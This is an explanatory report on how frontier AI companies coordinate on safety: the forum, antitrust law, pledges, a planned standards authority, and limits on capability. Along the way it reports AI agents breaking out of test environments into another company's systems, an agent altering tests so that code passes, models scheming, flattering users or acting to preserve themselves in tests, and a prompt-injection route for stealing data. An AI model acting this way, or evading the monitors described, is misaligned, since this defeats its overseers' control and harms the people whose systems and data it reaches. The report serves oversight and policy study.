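Lessons that members learn in private can reach other companies through the forum's published advice. By the end of July 2026, the forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and setting thresholds for safety frameworks. Many have cautious titles that refer to "preliminary" taxonomies or "emerging" practices, though a 2024 brief on evaluations already used the phrase "early best practices."

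Some of the advice is specific enough to check. In his testimony, Meserole discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. He suggested that, for riskier uses, no agent have all three of these abilities: reading private files, taking in untrusted material such as web pages, and sending messages out. An attacker can steal data most easily from an agent with all three, because a hidden instruction on a web page could tell it to email the files to the attacker. An auditor could examine an agent's permissions to see whether a company had followed this advice.

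Other publications describe a problem without recommending a response. The distillation brief describes several methods of copying, such as asking a model to show its reasoning on hard science problems and training another model on the results. It also notes that each method has innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. It recommends no particular defense, which would be unsurprising if the members had not discussed any.

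In November 2026 the forum proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The scale considers how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It could make the private exchanges more useful, because recipients would know which jailbreaks to test first. Companies outside the forum could also use it to rank the jailbreaks they find.

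The forum's advice can also reach formal standards. The forum comments on drafts from American government bodies and contributes to standards work. Meserole's testimony cites a project to standardize frameworks for frontier AI at INCITS, an American body for information technology standards. This is the normative route that DiMaggio and Powell described. The specialists at the six companies have rare experience, so their advice may well be the best available. But a practice can become a standard because the largest developers already follow it, even if no one has shown that it works. If regulators then accept the standard as proof of compliance, the result will be legal endogeneity.

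### Why competition law makes rivals cautious

Under American antitrust law, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever the motive. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason," weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, so company lawyers tend to be careful.

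Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to harm competition, but discussing a dangerous capability could reveal when a rival plans to release a model. Researchers can't easily tell what antitrust law allows. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason for not working together more, and busy researchers may not bother to ask for permission. The problem got worse in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but an answer often takes months.

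Agreements to slow down carry a much greater legal risk. Suppose three companies have each finished a new model, and another month of testing would save each of them $100 million by preventing accidents and lawsuits. A company that waits alone loses $300 million because customers go to its rivals. If all three wait, each loses only $50 million. No company will wait alone, but an agreement to wait would benefit all three and give the public safer models. Yet three companies with nothing left to test could sign the same agreement to keep selling an older product for longer, so a court would have to determine which purpose the agreement served.

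Courts have been unsympathetic to arguments that safety requires less competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

OpenAI nevertheless thinks the companies can cooperate under existing law. On September 15, 2026, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Google, though, has endorsed a bill that would create an exemption. The two companies may disagree less than they seem to, because a company can discuss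 tests and safeguards without agreeing to delay a product. The three companies' plan for a separate standards body also suggests that they think the law lets them do a good deal together. Lehane's statement doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit, but if the forum's members share little, it makes it harder for OpenAI to blame antitrust law.

Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries could also limit cooperation among competitors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that companies protected from legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). If Congress passed an exemption and members still shared little, that would be good evidence that the law had not been the main obstacle.

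### The proposed exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The bill would allow companies to exchange information and assistance about risks such as foreign theft or copying of models, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

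A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any purpose outside the exemption was insubstantial. It would also need internal controls to keep shared information from being used for other purposes. Even if the company met these conditions, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

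Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market division and boycotts. In the text, that list applies only to the clause on sharing information, not to the clause on joint delays. The main protections against abuse of the joint-delay clause are the company's burden of proof and the Justice Department's oversight. The public would have little chance to notice a problem, because the department would have to keep the notices secret.

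Supporters point to cybersecurity, where companies once had the same fears. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2015 Congress wrote a similar protection into law, and the Banks-Schiff bill borrows from it. An article in Just Security argues that a statement from the agencies would help again but would not be enough, since it would not bind private plaintiffs or state courts. The article is not a neutral source, because the people who wrote it drafted an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors. It acknowledges that the 2015 law may have done more to clarify what companies could do than to change it. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that Congress had struggled to agree on a long-term renewal of that law.

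The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements with some guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Another thought the developers had already shown that they lacked the incentives to protect the public, and wanted regulation instead. The Chamber doesn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

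The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). In September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said it had become part of the annual defense bill, but rated the chances of any AI proposal passing that year as slim. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. There is no public sign that the exemption has since become law.

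### Secrecy and outside checks

Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. Attackers could use a public collection of working jailbreaks, and a detailed account of how a model could help make a bioweapon might help someone make one. Secrecy also encourages companies to be candid with each other, as it does at INPO.

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations accept inspections, and a regulator can close a plant whose owner ignores the findings. The Frontier Model Forum's members have not accepted comparable oversight through the forum, so outsiders have to trust six companies' account of their own cooperation. Those companies also decide who may join, what counts as a shared risk and which practices to recommend. A smaller developer may later have to follow standards based on discussions it could not attend, and it may lack the staff or money to comply.

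The forum could answer some of these objections by publishing yearly totals. Suppose members shared 200 jailbreaks in a year, each with the five other companies, for 1,000 warnings. Suppose also that the jailbreak worked on the recipient's model in 300 cases, and that the recipient blocked it within a month in 270 of those. These totals would give an attacker almost no information, but readers could see whether members were acting on the warnings. An independent reviewer could check the records under a promise of confidentiality.

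The public record so far shows that the practice exists on paper. It offers only partial evidence of whether people carry it out, because the forum has reported exchanges in general terms and Meserole has testified about one subject on which the exchanges fell short. There is no public example of a member delaying a release or changing a safeguard because of another member's warning, and no data on whether the exchanges have reduced harm.

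## Joint pledges and the planned standards authority

AI companies also make public safety pledges together, often at a government's request. In July 2023 seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In late 2026 several of the same companies made new joint pledges, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an organization to turn such pledges into standards.

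### What the 2023 signatories did

The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The promise to share information included establishing or joining a forum for safety standards, and four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum that month. The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their promises.

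Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the sixteen companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever the documents showed it had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

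The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent, and Apple, which signed last, had the lowest, 13 percent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
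| Security of model weights | 23% |

The 92 percent figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models, and so had nothing to label, received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, which would still be the highest score in the table. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 percent.

The lowest average, for weight security, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another because they score the data company Palantir at zero in the first and 100 percent in the second. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

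A company that scored zero may still have done something, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It might have a good program for catching insiders but keep it secret so that spies can't learn how it works, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Still, at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each security question, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

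The scores can also overstate what a company has done. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for describing what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. All sixteen had also joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and so belonged to a forum for sharing information, but the researchers credited only seven with belonging to one that shared information about risks.

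The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they also include some of the richest developers, which can afford to write more reports. Most of the seven companies that earned a point for sharing information about risks earned it through membership itself. All six members had signed in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Inflection, the only other company that signed that July, scored 37 percent.

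The July 2023 version of the pledge applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 and its rivals could keep it without doing anything. For the companies that signed in September, the White House broadened the pledge to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

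The Accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is the developer's own monitoring during training and use, which should detect, for example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and gets into another company's computers. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the engineers fix what it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who judges whether the controls are working. The fourth is a committee of independent board members, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

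The protection that four layers give depends on how independent they are. If three of them, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee, each miss one problem in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one problem in 125 will get past all three. But if all three rely on the same monitoring logs, they will all miss a break-in that the logs don't record.

The layers may also be less new than they look. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024, for example, so the fourth layer may require little that OpenAI wasn't already doing.

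The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings could include xAI and Nvidia, which were not among the Frontier Model Forum's six members that summer. Two of those members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the Accord.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it has no enforcer and creates no legal duties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start."

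The Accord says more clearly than the 2023 commitments who inside a company should check on whom, but its auditors report to the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency. Wang and colleagues had recommended that six months after making a pledge, companies publish an account of what they have done. For the Accord, the deadline would be the end of March 2027.

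### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders from several countries, then ran further confidential talks. On December 4 it published the resulting principles and announced them in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, along with academics, officials and charities.

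One of the ten principles is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design," and another is that humans must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate," according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Others concern the environment, dignified work, and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens.

The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Its announcement names companies whose people took part in the work, which is weaker than naming companies that have promised to comply. Like the newsroom policies on AI, the principles are general enough for competitors to agree on, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken one. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed a stricter version or who objected to it.

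John Lazar, the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice. In his view, this includes making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. Outsiders could check whether a company had published the names of the people accountable.

### A standards authority without the government

The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI is more ambitious. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the United States create a body to test the most powerful systems before release, much as FINRA oversees American brokers. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, since the body would need expensive experts and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working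 to create an AI standards body* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body privately, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives a detailed summary in Chinese. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises and decide who is qualified to audit them. The last two tasks address weaknesses in the 2023 commitments and the Accord, which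 left companies to interpret their own promises.

The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

The companies first wanted the government involved. 李 writes that the White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further. Stan adds that the draft order lacked enough support inside the administration. Five days after news of the authority broke, Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the Accord, which has no regulator. The Accord may have attracted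 six signatures partly because it required so little.

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the test that determines which models it assesses, which gives its founders an advantage whether or not open models are included. If they are left out, dangerous ones may escape scrutiny. If they are included, their developers will have to meet standards that their largest competitors wrote. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who gets to write them.

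The people being considered to lead the authority come from a small circle. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government center that tests models. Few people know as much about the subject, but if he took the job, he would help set standards for OpenAI while having close ties to it.

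### Why FINRA can punish its members

FINRA is a private body funded by its member firms, but federal law gives it power over them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel these firms, and it can bar individual brokers from working for any member, so a broker can't avoid its discipline by resigning and continuing in the business.

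By law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't use that much public power without supervision.

The proposed AI authority would have only the private half of this arrangement. Stan reports that nobody has specified what enforcement powers it would have. Unless a law or contract prevented it, a developer that disliked a finding could leave, as chemical companies could leave Responsible Care, and keep selling its models. The authority could still gain influence if large customers or insurers required its approval, or if Congress gave it legal powers.

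The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December there was no public sign that they had done so.

### OpenAI and Anthropic debate a shared limit

While the authority was still being planned, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated a rule that would bind several companies. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits on how capable their models may become, measured by perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

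During pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a guess at a coin toss.

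OpenAI has privately measured its models' loss since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behavior had reached a specific milestone.

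On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to depend on how far AI exceeds people, and to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

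Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that companies' figures can't be compared because each company tests on its own code. Suppose the agreed limit is a loss of 0.80, below which a company must stop. A company whose code is repetitive and easy to predict would have to stop if its model scored 0.78, while a rival with an equally capable model but more unusual code could score 0.90 and keep going. A common test would solve this problem, but somebody would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

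Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path." He gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit based on loss would apply equally to both, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5.

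The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without an outside verifier, a company would report its own score on its own secret test and could choose code that made its model look weaker. An agreement among rivals to stop would also face the same competition-law problems as the Frontier Model Forum.

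The exchange spread the practice of disclosure. OpenAI published a measurement that it had kept private for years, and twelve days later its rival published the equivalent. The cause is unusually clear because Kaplan was answering OpenAI's proposal. However, the exchange ended without an agreed limit.

### The case for self-regulation

The signatories have some good arguments for governing themselves. Voluntary rules let companies try different methods before a law requires one of them, and companies that operate in many countries can follow the same rules everywhere, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The developers also have much of the expertise and computing power that serious testing needs. A pledge takes effect sooner than a law, and in September 2026 the practical alternative to the Accord was probably no federal agreement.

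In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Companies have reason to want that confidence, since a Reuters/Ipsos poll published that month found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. But Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that a pledge can win that confidence whether or not it makes the technology safer.

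David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the law would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International. The delay matters most for the risks that the companies themselves call catastrophic, because a lawsuit can't undo the harm. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

OpenAI itself has made one of the better arguments for government involvement. In *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), it wrote that the federal government has abilities "no private company can replicate," including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. A private authority could write sensible rules for audits and incident reports, but it could not easily judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon whose details are secret.

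李 reports that a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical for another reason. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new organization, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The forum is three years old, and three of its four founders are now planning another body.

### How to tell whether a pledge changed anything

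A company could give evidence that the Accord had changed its conduct by naming its auditor, publishing one serious problem the auditor found, and showing that it delayed a release until it had fixed the problem. Hiring an auditor would prove little by itself, because California passed a law on AI audit standards in the same month as the Accord, and a company that hires an auditor in 2027 may only be preparing to comply with that law.

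Microsoft and Amazon are a rough comparison group, since they did not sign the Accord but probably face much the same state laws. If the six signatories gave their auditors more access than those two companies did, the Accord would be a more likely cause. With so few companies, though, internal records would be better evidence than averages. For example, a board committee's minutes might show that managers wanted to release a model but the directors refused because of the third layer's findings.

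The standards authority would face a harder test, because its founders would fund it and be among the first companies it judged. FINRA publishes the names of the firms and brokers it disciplines. If the AI authority did the same, the public could see whether it failed a model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and whether the company then held the model back.

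## Safety researchers who work across company lines

AI companies compete for customers, but their safety researchers often work together. They change employers, write joint papers, meet at invitation-only workshops and deal with the same outside evaluators. Practices can spread through these contacts even between companies that have signed no agreement.

### What moves when people move

Engineers in other industries have long shared knowledge with competitors. Von Hippel (1987), in *Cooperation between Rivals*, found that engineers at American steel minimills routinely helped engineers at rival firms with technical problems, and expected help in return. Such sharing makes most sense when the information helps the recipient without losing the giver much business, as is true of much safety work. A company that shares a better test for dishonesty may help a rival make its model more honest,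 but it probably won't lose many customers.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) studied semiconductor patents and found that ideas spread within a region partly because engineers moved between local firms. They could follow an idea from one firm to the next because patents cite earlier patents, but a safety researcher who takes a testing habit to a new job leaves no such citation.

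The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) popularized the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what to do about it. Members can keep those beliefs when they change employers, so these communities are one source of normative isomorphism.

Three careers show how closely the AI safety community is connected. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and then at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the same institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni helped start Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for several developers, before he joined OpenAI. Most of these details come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three wrote in October 2026 after OpenAI fired them.

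Researchers' moves between companies are documented, but there is little record of what each person changed at a new employer. Workshops leave even fewer records. Many follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so a practice could spread widely from such a meeting without anyone outside being able to trace it. Joint papers are easier to study because they have dates and named authors.

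### The call to keep models' reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second program, called a monitor, can scan this text for signs of trouble. Suppose an AI agent is fixing a faulty program and writes that it will alter the test so that the program appears to pass. The monitor could flag that sentence before the agent acts.

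In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called on developers to protect this source of information. They warned that it was imperfect and that changes in how companies train or design models could destroy it. Wang was also an author, and the three say they started the project. The paper had 41 authors:

| Employer in July 2025 | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
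| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Amazon and Magic | 1 each |
| Evaluators, universities and others | 10 |

Four more experts endorsed it, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, OpenAI co-founders who by then worked at newer companies. None of the authors or endorsers listed Microsoft, xAI or a Chinese developer as an employer.

No company signed the paper, which carried a note that it represented the authors' own views and not necessarily those of their institutions. Still, some authors had a lot of influence over what their employers did. OpenAI's contributors included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Mark Chen, now its chief research officer. OpenAI later hired Korbak and Balesni, so it is hard to tell whether they brought the norm to the company or OpenAI hired them because its leaders already agreed with it.

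Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to create standard measures of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if the reasoning became less readable during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

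These were mild requests. The paper set no minimum score and accepted that a developer might give up some readability for a large improvement in a model's behavior. The paper raised a reasonable concern for a young field, that a firm commitment could rule out better safety methods. But without such a commitment, a company could release a much less readable model and still follow the paper's advice, as long as it had weighed the loss and reported it.

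Competition discourages companies from keeping their models' reasoning readable, much as it discourages a company from delaying a release alone. If a new design made models 20 percent cheaper to run but their reasoning unreadable, each company might adopt it for fear that its rivals would. A shared professional norm against such designs makes researchers at all of the companies more likely to object, but the companies would still have a financial reason to adopt them.

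### From a joint paper to company practice

OpenAI put part of the norm in writing within weeks of the paper. When it released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, it reported that it had not directly trained their written reasoning to look a certain way, so that developers could monitor it. OpenAI had treated its earlier reasoning models similarly, so the paper can't have been the original cause of the practice. In December 2025, OpenAI also published a set of tests for how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, which was one of the paper's recommendations.

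Researchers at Google DeepMind also worked on measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites the July paper, and Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah helped write both. It proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. The paper includes a prompt that lets any capable language model do the scoring, so another company could adopt the method cheaply. This is good evidence that the norm influenced later research, but it is harder to show that it influenced product decisions.

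In 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed its models' written reasoning to the system that graded them during part of their training, including in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A company that didn't take the norm against this seriously would have had little reason to look for the error or publish it. But outsiders know only about the errors that companies find and choose to report.

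OpenAI's record is less clear. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Korbak helped with OpenAI's investigation into why its Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. They quote Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying publicly that this kind of monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." No developer is known to have held back a model or returned to an earlier version because its reasoning had become harder to read.

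The norm is also changing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that newer models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning casts doubt on the method's future. It proposes training models to be easy to monitor and finds that this works in several settings, though nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training. OpenAI, by contrast, left the reasoning alone in gpt-oss. Two companies could therefore both say they protect readable reasoning while training their models in opposite ways. Boxenbaum and Jonsson warned about this kind of diffusion without similarity.

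### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company gave the other access through its developer interface and relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. This was more access than ordinary customers get, but neither company inspected the other's training process.

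OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mainly on whether they followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behavior such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

The companies published separate reports in August 2025, and each company included results that reflected badly on its own models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in much of the testing, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The Claude models made fewer errors as a result, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

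These comparisons were rough because each company had designed its tests around its own models. The exercise was probably more useful for exposing assumptions built into those tests. For example, a team that has only tested models that refuse when unsure may not notice that its scoring rewards refusal until it tests a model that guesses.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, which it had already released, improved on several of the weaknesses. OpenAI did not show that Anthropic's findings had caused the improvements, and the model came out only weeks after the tests. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and neither appears to have published a second round. The methods and results are public, but it is only plausible that the exercise changed either company's decisions.

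### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. They signed it after OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter used the word "pacing," which Wang had coined. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

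OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit that had helped design the first safety frameworks, to investigate the break-in. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, examined internal records and published a report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also helped with the investigation while working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

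OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the beginning of October. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

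The researchers describe what happened differently:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies it, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.
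- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she says, and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three also deny leaking information about Astra to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about concerns over monitoring the model. They argue that the leak damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies.

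OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

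The public evidence isn't enough to settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the rules or described the violations. The researchers give more detail, but they have a stake in the dispute, and much of their account depends on conversations that only they have described. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that it was developing its rules for the investigation "in real time." Dated copies of the written policies in force that summer might show which description is closer.

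A company has good reasons to control such conversations. Someone investigating a break-in learns about weaknesses that an attacker could use, and an evaluator that works for several developers could accidentally pass one client's secrets to another. But the same control lets a company cut off an embarrassing exchange. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, METR lost its technical contact in a single meeting. His former employer also decides who replaces him and what that person may discuss.

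The three researchers still have their skills, and California law voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. They can use their general knowledge at another company, but they can't share OpenAI's confidential information or speak for OpenAI. Their claim that the firings frightened former colleagues into silence is plausible, but nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now talk to outsiders less.

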